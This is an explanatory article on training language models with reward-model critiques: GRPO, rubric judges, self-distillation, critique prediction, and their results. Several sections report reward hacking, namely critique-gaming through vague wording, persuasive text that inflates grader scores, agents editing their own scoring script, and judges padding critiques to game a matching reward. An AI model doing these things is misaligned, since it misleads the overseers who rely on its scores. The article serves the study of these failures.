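# Should a policy model see the critiques its reward model writes?

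## What is a reward model's critique, and where can it go?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then shape how it answers in post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is the policy, a term for any rule that picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an output. Researchers also call the reward model the judge or the grader.

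A simple check can score a sum or a computer program, but no such check exists for an essay or a piece of medical advice, so developers use another language model to score those. Increasingly, that model writes an assessment, called a critique, before it gives a number. Standard reinforcement learning passes on only the number. Some researchers now also give the critique to the policy, which may teach it to do the task better or to produce what the scoring model rates highly.

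### One step of training

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models. Take a prompt that asks for a short essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. One step then goes like this:

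1. The policy writes a group of different essays. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, but four will do here.
2. The reward model scores them: 3, 5, 5 and 7 out of 10.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the essay's advantage, A = (score − average) / standard deviation. With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.
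4. The program changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the best essay becomes more probable and the worst less so. The two average essays have no effect.

A cap limits how far any one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, though many implementations omit the penalty.

This method is imprecise because, in its basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an essay gets the same advantage. If the 7-point essay contains a false statistic, the update makes that statistic more likely along with the good parts of the essay. This effect averages out over many groups, provided that better essays contain fewer such errors. If all four essays get the same score, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

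### How a judge turns words into a score

An older type of reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns only a number. Developers train it on people's preferences between pairs of outputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call this the scalar approach. They distinguish it from a semi-scalar approach, which produces a critique and a number, and a generative approach, which produces only text, from which a program extracts the number. Their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles suited to the question, critiques each answer against them, and gives scores from 1 to 10. Its critiques vary from run to run, so they run it several times on the same answers and add up the scores. "Generative reward model" below means any judge that writes an assessment and derives its score from it.

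Reward models seem to score answers more accurately when they write a critique first. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a critique and then compute a score from both the answer and the critique. They report that it ranked answers 3.7% to 7.3% more accurately than standard reward models and language-model judges. So a critique can be worth producing even if the policy never sees it.

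Many judges also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The rubric can also list undesirable properties, and the policy earns their weight by avoiding them. Suppose the rubric for the essay gives 2 points for a clear position, 5 for evidence behind factual claims and 3 for a reply to the main objection. An essay with a position and a reply but no evidence gets 5 out of 10. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge gives a reason for each verdict, and together the reasons form a critique. Developers already train large models with rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a rubric-guided generative reward model for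 tasks that are hard to verify, in which the policy itself does the judging.

A reward model's critique does not necessarily explain its score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and compared their critiques with human ones. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20–30% of their correct choices. In one example, the judge rightly prefers one account of the French Revolution, but it does so because of the structure and calls both accounts factually correct, although the human critic had found historical errors in the other. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason. That reason can harm the policy only if the policy sees the critique as well as the verdict.

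### Where the critique can go

Suppose the judge writes that one of the 5-point essays has a clear position and a good reply to the worry about poorer commuters, but gives no evidence for its claim that a charge cut one city's traffic in half.

In standard GRPO, the program extracts the score of 5 and discards the rest of the critique. The policy can still learn to supply evidence, but only if some essays in the group happen to include it and score higher as a result.

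The critique can instead go into the policy's context, the text it is given as input. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the original prompt, the first attempt and the critique into a new prompt, and the policy then writes a second attempt. *CriticGen* (2026) uses one model to score an answer, diagnose its weaknesses, suggest a fix and rewrite the answer, all under the same rubric.

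Training can also use the second attempt to improve the policy's first attempts. If the revised essay cites a traffic survey and scores 8, Song and colleagues make the policy more likely to write that essay from the original prompt, without the critique.

Another arrangement shows the critique only to a teacher, usually a copy of the policy model. The teacher is no more capable than the policy, but it has the critique in its prompt. The policy sees only the original prompt and learns to match the teacher. Researchers call this self-distillation, and they also use the term for Song and colleagues' method, in which the policy itself reads the critique before writing the revision. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the idea to training a judge. The teacher's prompt contains an expert's rubric, while the judge has to propose its own.

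The policy can also learn to predict the judge's critique from the prompt and the essay, in the same way that it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. Song and colleagues add this training to normal reinforcement learning. As a useful by-product, the policy can then criticise its own drafts without a judge.

Finally, the critique can go back to the judge. Perhaps a person checks it and finds that the essay did give its evidence, in a footnote that the judge overlooked. Wang and colleagues use human critiques to train the judge, which earns a reward for the right verdict and a bonus if the main points of its critique match the human's. *EnGRICH* (2026), which also draws on human critiques, splits a judge's critique into single claims before matching them by meaning. The policy sees none of this and benefits only through better scores later on. (The training methods themselves, and what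 they gain, are a subject of their own.)

### Reading a critique and training on it

These arrangements differ in how long the critique's influence lasts. A critique in the context affects the current answer, and its influence ends with the conversation. Reinforcement learning on second attempts changes the weights, but it mainly teaches the model how to use a critique when it has one. On most of their tasks, Song and colleagues found that such training led to about the same first-attempt performance (the quality of answers given without a critique) as training on scores alone. Ordinary users want a good answer the first time, so a developer who hopes to gain from critiques has a reason to train their effects into the weights.

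Training a policy on revisions based on a judge's critiques also teaches it the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge overvalues headings and its critiques repeatedly recommend more of them. Reading one such critique leads a policy to add headings to one essay, but training on thousands of the resulting revisions may lead it to add headings to everything, including a letter of condolence, for people who have never dealt with that judge. A developer can easily delete a bad critique from a prompt, but to remove a trained habit, someone has to notice it and then train the policy further.

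### How a score can rise when the work does not

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary because the rubric rewards good organisation and the judge counts the summary as good organisation, whatever the content. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

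Critique-gaming is a form of this that requires a critique. The policy changes its output so that the objections stop while the faults remain. For example, after a critique that the claim about traffic lacks evidence, the policy might write that "many observers report" a sharp fall. The new wording is vague enough to escape the objection, but the essay is no better supported. One way to catch this is to have a judge compare the drafts without seeing the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses such a comparison as one of its rewards for training critics. The judge gives 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse.

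Evaluator-specific persuasion refers to features of an output that raise one judge's score without improving the output. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to incorrect solutions of maths problems. All 14 judges they tested were susceptible and often gave inflated scores. GPT-4o, the most robust, still scored such solutions up to 4.2% higher. The researchers added the persuasion by hand, so the result shows that the weakness exists, but not whether a policy would find it in training.

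Reward tampering targets the process that computes the reward, rather than the output being scored. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that alters the source code of its own reward function. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, observed something close to this with small language models. They asked agents to improve a machine-learning model's test score and left the scoring script in a folder the agents could edit. In about half of the episodes, the agents tried to change how the score was produced, without being told to. Computing the score from a protected copy of the script prevented tampering from succeeding.

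*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats tampering as one kind of reward hacking, whereas *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) cites a distinction between exploiting a flaw in the reward process and modifying the process. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate judge helps against a policy that exploits the judge's errors, but not against an agent that can rewrite the score.

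The training score doesn't show any of this, because it goes up either way. Researchers therefore measure the policy's outputs with a gold judge, which is a stronger or independent evaluator, or an exact check, that is never used to train the policy. The method goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which trained the policy against one reward model and treated another's scores as the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the finding that the gold score rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

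Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they had both the training judge and a gold judge, about twenty times as expensive, grade answers to medical questions. The two scores rose together until around step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. The divergence is therefore better evidence than the gap, though it isn't conclusive, because the gold judge might make different errors on different kinds of answer.

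A gold judge that uses a bad rubric can also repeat the rubric's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the model from before training when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate.

### The arguments in outline

One argument for showing critiques to the policy is that they can contain more information than a score. Song and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries a single bit per attempt, whereas a critique can locate an error, name a broken constraint or propose a fix. The difference matters most on hard tasks. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts before it can learn much from the score, but it might learn how to improve from a critique of a single failure. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with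 only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, their method did worse. A generative reward model writes critiques anyway, so discarding them seems wasteful.

The argument against showing critiques to the policy is that a critique also describes the judge. Some of its information would help the policy satisfy any competent reader, but some would only help it predict this particular judge. The policies that Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues trained saw only scores, and they still found their judges' weak points. Critiques that identify which phrases raised the score might save a policy much of that search, and the flawed critiques that Wang and colleagues counted would give it bad reasons along with good ones. We can only infer how much faster the policy would learn to game the judge, because no published experiment compares gaming with critiques visible and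 hidden while holding everything else fixed.

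## What does a critique tell the policy that a score does not?

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and it carries that much only if the policy passes half the time. If the policy passes once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is the expected failure. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. A 200-word critique can carry far more, but its usefulness depends on how many wrong answers it lets the policy rule out.

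### What it is worth to know where the error is

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked this out for a simple problem. A learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps and n options for each step. After every attempt, it gets the same type of feedback. They measure difficulty by the length of the longest series of attempts in which the earlier feedback leaves each next attempt's reward uncertain. The table shows how this length grows and, ignoring constant factors, its value for five steps with ten options each.

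| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | n^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first wrong step is | n × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

A learner told only whether its whole solution is right may have to try every combination of options. If it is told where the first error is, it can solve one step at a time, trying at most ten options at each, and if it is also given the correction, it doesn't have to search for the right option.

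These gains require feedback that the learner can interpret and that is unbiased, meaning that the true description of the problem fits the feedback at least as well, on average, as any false one. An exact checker gives unbiased feedback. A judge that repeatedly recommends headings may not, if the goal is a good essay. But if the goal is a high score from that judge, its recommendations are accurate feedback, and the same mathematics suggests that a learner could discover the judge's preferences much faster from critiques than from scores.

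### When success is rare

Song and colleagues prove a related result about ordinary training on scores. Take a task on which the policy succeeds with probability e and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each attempt suggests a change to the weights, and the program multiplies that change by the reward, so failures contribute nothing. Now pick any one direction in which the weights could move. Let m be the average push in that direction among the successes, and let s be the typical size of those pushes (their root mean square). Over all attempts, the average push is e·m and the typical size is √e·s. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second:

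SNR = e·m / (√e·s) = √e · (m/s) ≤ √e

The last step holds because an average can't exceed the root mean square. The number of attempts needed to learn even whether the weights should move forwards or backwards grows as 1/SNR², so it is at least on the order of 1/e.

With e = 0.01, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.1 and the policy needs about 100 attempts. On average one of them succeeds, but there is a 37% chance that none do. In a GRPO group of 64 attempts, all of them fail 53% of the time, and the group is then useless for training. At e = 0.0001, the policy needs about 10,000 attempts. A critic, however, can comment on every failure. Song and colleagues mention policies that get stuck claiming that every problem is infeasible. Such a policy gets a zero each time it is wrong, with no hint that a solution exists, whereas a critic can point to a solution.

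Song and colleagues also show that more attempts don't always help, because the successful ones may all push the weights in the same few directions and leave others almost unchanged. Training the policy to predict critiques can supply a signal in the neglected directions if the critiques are varied enough. Song and colleagues prove that this training changes the model's internal representation, but not that it improves the model's answers. Their analysis also assumes that all attempts come from the initial policy, so it describes early training at best.

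The rare-success result applies to rewards that are zero for nearly every attempt. A judge that marks essays out of ten rarely gives all of them the same mark, so the policy usually has some differences to learn from. So the mathematical case for critiques is strongest for puzzles and proofs, where an exact check can often supply the score, and weaker for essays and advice, which need a judge.

Some of the information in a critique may also come from the critic's own knowledge of the subject. In experiments by Song and colleagues, a 235-billion-parameter model wrote critiques for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The researchers instructed the critic to focus on correctness and logic and to give concrete hints in under 200 words. A critic no larger than the policy might have fewer useful hints to give.

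### Improving text without changing the weights

Critiques can help without any training. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a language model with fixed weights improves a piece of text over up to 1,000 rounds. In each round, the model reads the best version so far and the feedback on earlier versions, then writes a new version. An evaluator picks the better of the two and explains its choice. The next round starts from the better version, and the model keeps the explanation whichever version wins.

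In their main test, the text was a drug molecule, which chemists can write as a string of characters. The molecule had to bind to a given protein and also resemble a usable drug. A docking program estimates the strength of the binding, and a formula combines it with a drug-likeness rating between 0 and 1:

score = binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares two candidate molecules for one protein. The first scores 5.0. The second is metoprolol, a widely prescribed drug that acts on this protein, but it scores only 4.2. The scores alone don't show that the first molecule binds more weakly (6.8 against 7.1) and scores higher because of its drug-likeness (0.82 against 0.71). The full feedback includes these figures and a likely cause of the weaker binding: the first molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical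 group that helps metoprolol attach to the protein, so a chemist would try adding one and keeping the rest.

Across six proteins, Feedback Descent averaged a score of 9.91, compared with 8.90 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for molecules. The best molecules in a reference database of 260,000 averaged 9.89. Stanford AI Lab reports that REINVENT needed 3.8 times as many docking runs as Feedback Descent.

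That comparison changes several things at once, because a general language model also has knowledge of chemistry that REINVENT lacks. Lee and colleagues tested the value of feedback more directly by keeping the language model and removing some or all of the feedback. When the model was told only whether each new molecule was better than the previous one, the average fell to 8.17. With no feedback, it was 8.13. So the explanations accounted for nearly all the gain from feedback, which fits what Song and colleagues found when they replaced their critiques with a bare verdict.

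All of this feedback came from chemistry software, database searches for similar compounds and the docking program, not from a judge's opinion. The docking score only estimates real binding, and a long search might exploit its errors, but persuasive wording can't raise it. The result is therefore good evidence that detailed feedback helps, but much weaker evidence about critiques from a reward model.

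Lee and colleagues did run one experiment in which the feedback was a matter of taste. GPT-5-mini compared drawings under five sets of instructions, each favouring a style such as ink wash, stained glass or retro arcade games. Drawings of the same subject came to look quite different depending on which instructions the judge had. After five rounds, they also won at least half, and usually nearly all, of their comparisons with drawings by a model that had been given the judge's full rubric beforehand. Extra attempts may explain part of that advantage. Still, the critiques evidently conveyed a good deal about each judge's criteria, which was the aim here because the task was to satisfy the judge.

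### Information about the task and information about the judge

A critique can contain task information, which would help the policy satisfy any competent evaluator, and grader information, which only helps it predict this particular judge. For most purposes, a developer wants the policy to learn only the task information.

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale, and the policy answers: "Bread goes stale because it dries out. Keep it in the fridge to slow this down." The judge gives this 4 out of 10 and writes:

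> The advice about the fridge is wrong, because bread goes stale faster there. The answer is too brief for a question that asks for an explanation. It would be more convincing if it cited a source. I also prefer answers that open with a one-sentence summary in bold.

The sentence about the fridge is task information. Anyone who knows about bread would make the same objection, and a reader who followed the advice would end up with worse bread.

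The sentence about the bold summary is information about the grader, since it has nothing to do with bread and little to do with what the user needs. But if the developer's customers have asked for bold summaries, the sentence describes a requirement of the task.

The complaint about brevity is harder to classify. The answer leaves out something important, so a longer one might well be better. But the complaint doesn't specify what is missing, and the policy could satisfy it by adding two sentences about the history of baking. If the complaint had been that the answer doesn't explain what happens to the starch, it would clearly have been task information.

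The request for a source is harder still. A real source lets the reader check the answer, and many competent evaluators would welcome one. But if this judge never looks sources up, an invented one will score just as well. Whether the policy learns about good answers or about the judge then depends on how it responds and whether the response earns a reward.

A policy can also learn about the grader from what the critique leaves out. Bread goes stale mainly because its starch slowly crystallises, which happens even in a sealed bag. The judge objected to the storage advice but not to the faulty explanation, which blamed drying. After enough critiques like this, a policy could learn that the judge checks practical advice more carefully than causal explanations. A developer could delete the sentence about bold summaries, but deleting sentences would not fix the omission.

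One could sort the sentences of a real critique by revising the answer in response to one sentence at a time and showing each revision to other judges who haven't read the critique. If they prefer the revision, that sentence probably contained task information. The method fails if these judges share the critic's tastes.

### Does the critique explain the score?

The judge's reasons may have little to do with its score, though the argument so far has assumed a connection. Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26% of the correct choices made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those made by a smaller model that its developers had trained specifically as a judge. In mathematics, by contrast, they found that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because a right answer is hard to guess.

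Training a judge on its verdicts alone may make the problem worse. When a judge guesses correctly, GRPO also reinforces whatever critique came before the guess. Wang, Liu and colleagues, another team at Alibaba, measured the effect in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). They split human explanations into single reasons, had each judge list its own, and calculated what share of the human reasons the judge had found. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a vague remark couldn't count several times. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share. When they also rewarded the judge for its reasons, and gave it nothing if the verdict was wrong, the share rose from 25% to 37%.

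The best of the 19 existing models they tested found only about 40% of the human reasons. That figure probably understates the judges' ability, since a judge can spot a real fault that the human didn't mention. Both teams also used human explanations from the same dataset, so their results are not fully independent.

In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user asks for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both correctly prefer the second of two answers. The reasons o3 gives are that the first answer breaks the limit and never names the product, whereas o3-mini cites the second answer's heading "Under 100 Characters", its emoji and its clearly labelled options. It gives none of the human expert's four reasons and doesn't check the length of either answer.

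Rewarding a critic for agreeing with human critiques is a partial remedy, but the critic can game that reward too. Wang and colleagues first rewarded their judge for the proportion of human points it covered. The judge learned to make too many points, and its reward rose while its benchmark performance fell. They switched to a measure that also penalises points the human didn't make. But late in a long training run, the judge began repeating the same points, and its verdicts got worse even as the reward for its critiques rose. They then instructed the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

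With these corrections, the training produced more informative critiques. The judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained only on verdicts. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues also gave critiques from both judges to a stronger model, which had to revise answers using the critiques alone. The stronger model solved 87.2% of a set of programming problems with the first judge's critiques and 82.3% with those of the verdict-only judge. On mathematics the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

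Models seem to be poor at recognising bad critiques, which makes it hard to use another model to filter them out. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct. When the models could compare a critique's main points with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and it suggests that a reliable filter would need human critiques, which are expensive.

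These studies all measure whether a judge's reasons resemble a human's, but not whether those reasons produced the score, which is called faithfulness. A judge could give excellent reasons and still have decided on some other basis, even if it wrote the critique before the score. A more direct test would be to fix only the fault the judge named and see whether the score rises. Rubrics tie the score more closely to the stated reasons, because a program calculates it from the judge's verdict on each criterion, but the judge may still reach any of those verdicts for a bad reason.

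What a policy learns from a poor critique depends on whether the critique is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reason for the reward model's choice. The critique by o3-mini may well have been faithful, since the heading "Under 100 Characters" could have swayed the model's choice. A policy that read the critique could learn to raise its score by putting that heading above text of any length.

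An unfaithful critique would lead the policy to make changes that don't affect the score. If training rewards only revisions that score higher, the policy should gradually learn to ignore such critiques. If the policy is trained to predict the critiques, or to imitate its revisions regardless of their scores, it would learn a false account of what makes an answer good.

One of the drug-design experiments gives a rough idea of how much harm wrong critiques do. Lee and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each one referred to the wrong molecules. The average score fell to 7.81, compared with 8.13 for no feedback, although the mismatched feedback did worse than none on only three of the six proteins. Shuffling half of the explanations lowered the score from 10.62 to 10.21 for one protein and from 10.19 to 8.75 for another. Shuffling produces random errors, which may partly cancel out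 over many rounds, whereas a judge is likely to repeat its mistakes.

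## How can critiques be trained into a policy, and how much does it gain?

An early method trained the model to imitate its own revised answers. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and tested it on a larger scale in 2023, mainly on summaries. A person wrote a critique of the model's summary, the model wrote several revisions with the critique in its prompt, and a selection step picked the best one. Training then made the model more likely to produce that revision from the original prompt alone, as if a person had written it.

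A model trained by imitation learns nothing from bad revisions, because the program discards them, and this method does poorly in later comparisons. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate successful revisions, which raised its average on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, from 32.0% to 35.2%. Ordinary GRPO, which uses no critiques, reached 41.2%. More recent methods therefore build critiques into reinforcement learning.

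### Teaching the first attempt with the second

Song and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from text feedback, or RLTF. It has two versions. The one they call self-distillation works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of attempts at a problem. Song and colleagues used groups of eight.
2. A checker or judge scores each attempt, and a critic writes a critique of it.
3. The policy reads the problem, its attempt and the critique, and writes a second attempt. The instructions forbid it to mention the critique or the earlier attempt, because the new answer has to make sense as a reply to the original problem.
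4. The checker or judge scores the second attempts.
5. The training program makes good second attempts more likely, and bad ones less likely, given the original problem alone.

The update in step 5 is

update = (1/N) · Σᵢ (rᵢ′ − b) · ∇ log π(yᵢ′ | x), with b = (1/N) · Σⱼ rⱼ

Here x is the original problem, yᵢ′ is a second attempt and rᵢ′ is its score. The rⱼ are the scores of the N first attempts, so the baseline b is their average. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(yᵢ′ | x) makes yᵢ′ a more likely reply to x. The program adds this update to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts.

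The choice of baseline can determine whether the policy learns from helpful critiques. Suppose two of the eight first attempts are right, so b = 0.25, and the critiques help the policy get all eight second attempts right. Each second attempt then gets an advantage of +0.75, and the policy learns from all of them. GRPO would normally compare the second attempts with their own average, which is 1, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

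This would happen often. If each second attempt succeeds with probability p, all N of them get the same score with probability

p^N + (1 − p)^N

With eight attempts and a 95% success rate, about 66% of groups would give no update, and at a 99% success rate, about 92% would. With the first-attempt baseline, a group in which every revision succeeds gives no update only if the first attempts were all right too, in which case there is nothing left to teach. Song and colleagues compared the two baselines on a logic puzzle and on mathematics problems, and their first-attempt baseline did clearly better. They also considered subtracting the score of each revision's own first attempt, but that is usually noisier and gives zero whenever both attempts are right.

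Strictly, the update should also correct for the fact that the policy wrote the second attempts after reading a critique, and might have been very unlikely to write them without it. The standard correction multiplies each term by the probability of the answer without the critique, divided by its probability with it. This ratio is useless for long answers, because small differences at each token multiply over hundreds of tokens. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than 10^61. Song and colleagues left the correction out, which made training more stable and improved the results.

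The formula implies that leaving it out has a side effect, which Song and colleagues did not measure. Suppose every critique includes advice to add headings, and all eight revisions have headings and the right answer. Each revision gets +0.75, so the update makes both the correct reasoning and the headings more likely, even though the headings didn't affect the score. In ordinary GRPO, a feature that doesn't affect the score becomes neither more nor less likely on average. Self-distillation can therefore train a critic's preferences into the policy even when an exact checker scores the answers.

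### Learning to predict the critique

The other version of RLTF adds critique prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. The program maximises

expected reward over both attempts − λ · (average of −log π(critique | problem, attempt))

with λ set to 0.2. The policy now gets a detailed signal from every failure, including failures in groups where all the scores are zero. The hope is that learning to predict criticism also improves problem-solving. To predict the remark that a certain move in a maze is valid, for example, the policy needs some internal record of which moves are valid, and it can use the same record when it solves a maze.

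Predicting critiques seems to work much better when it is added to reinforcement learning than when it replaces it. Zhang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on critiques alone, and its average score rose only from 32.0% to 34.8%.

Song and colleagues trained the policy to predict the critic's critiques, then let it criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds. Accuracy rose for a few rounds and then levelled off. In mathematics, rewarding the policy for useful self-critiques made little difference unless it had also learned to predict the critic's critiques.

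### Results with exact checks

The policy in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was the 235-billion-parameter model described earlier. The table gives first-attempt performance. "Critiques in context" means reinforcement learning on both attempts without either of the new methods.

| Test | Before training | Scores only | Critiques in context | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
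|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
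| AIME24, trained on DeepMath | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

In Knights and Knaves, the policy has to work out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie, based on what they say about each other. In Binary Matrix, it has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it has to find a route through a maze. DAPO and DeepMath are training sets of math problems.

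The most informative comparison is between critiques in context and self-distillation, because the policy sees critiques and writes second attempts in both. On Knights and Knaves, the policy trained with critiques in context learned to use them, solving 64% of puzzles by its second attempt, but its first attempts were no better than those of a policy that had never seen a critique. Self-distillation more than doubled first-attempt accuracy. Binary Matrix is an exception. Critiques in context were enough there, and Song and colleagues don't explain why.

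The puzzle gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with 200 test problems per puzzle. But the same program generated the training and test puzzles, so the policy had nearly 20,000 chances to practise each type. The mathematics tests are less similar to the training problems, and the gains on them are smaller, at 2 to 8 percentage points on MATH500 and at most about one more problem out of 30 on AIME24.

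On MATH500, training made the policy nearly as good without a critique as it had originally been with one. Before training, it solved 37.6% of the problems on its own and 58.3% after one critique. After training on DAPO, its first attempts solved 54.8% with self-distillation and 56.7% with critique prediction. On Knights and Knaves, one critique raised the untrained policy's accuracy only from 5.8% to 11.9%. The large gain from training there built up over many rounds, as the policy got better at both solving puzzles and using critiques.

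Self-distillation did worse with bare verdicts than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. When training only put the critique in the context, using bare verdicts instead made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, presumably because that training hardly carried over to first attempts anyway.

This comparison shows that the content of the critiques matters, but it doesn't show which part matters. Some of the critiques contain the solution. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the policy claims that a maze has no route, and the critic lists every cell on the way to the destination. In another, the policy adds incorrectly and the critic supplies the correct total, 56,841. Part of the gain may therefore come from a much larger model giving a smaller one the answers, and developers could provide those answers without critiques.

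### Using critiques when the policy is stuck

After ordinary GRPO, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy still failed all four of its attempts on 29% of the training questions. They had it retry those questions with different kinds of critique. It solved 7.1% of them when told only that its answer was wrong, 6.9% when also given the correct final answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique from another model, although only 60% of these step-by-step critiques were valid. Explaining the steps evidently helped far more than giving the final answer, but a step-by-step critique can contain much of the solution.

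The training method Critique-GRPO uses critiques only when every attempt in a group fails. The policy then uses them to revise its attempts, and the program adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. Suppose eight attempts fail and one correct revision joins them. The average score is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. Without the revision, all eight attempts would have had an advantage of zero. In a step called policy shaping, the program also gives extra weight to the words in a revision that the policy would have been unlikely to write from the original prompt.

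Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% on the eight tests, compared with 42.7% for the best score-only method. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, it raised the average from 64.5% to 68.3%. It took 2% to 7% more computing time than GRPO.

These averages give small tests a lot of influence. Nearly two thirds of the older model's gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, where it got nine more right. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it did slightly worse than the score-only method, at 77.8% against 78.4%. Scores rose by about one to three points on four of the other six tests, so the method probably helps, but by less than the average suggests.

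Only part of the gain comes from the content of the critiques. When each critique was just a statement that the solution was incorrect, the older model still reached 44.6% and the newer one 66.0%, so the content accounts for about 2.5 and 2.2 points. The rest comes from retrying failed questions and from how the program uses the successes. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, training on a random revision added 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and policy shaping added 3.1. The 0.6 points don't measure the full value of critiques, because policy shaping works on revisions that the critiques made possible.

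A critic doesn't need to be larger than the policy. The older model reached 47.1% with GPT-4o as critic, 46.8% with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 48.0% with DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to criticise mathematical reasoning. The differences are too small to rank the critics, but the similar scores make it less likely that the gains depend on knowledge transferred from a large model. Longer critiques didn't help. The average was 47.1% with critiques of about 680 tokens and 46.0% with critiques of about 2,080.

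*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that puts several failed attempts at the same problem, along with the critique of each, into one prompt. The policy can then combine the correct parts of different attempts. For example, one attempt may have set up an equation correctly and another may have solved a similar equation correctly. If the group's average score is very low, a successful revision replaces one of the failures. The policy also earns rewards for revising well, so that later revisions become more useful for training.

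On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.2% when trained with GRPO and 60.3% when trained with GOLF. Removing the critiques from GOLF lowered the results in mathematics by 4.9%, and removing the other failed attempts lowered them by 6.6%. So the policy learned at least as much from its other failed attempts as from the critiques.

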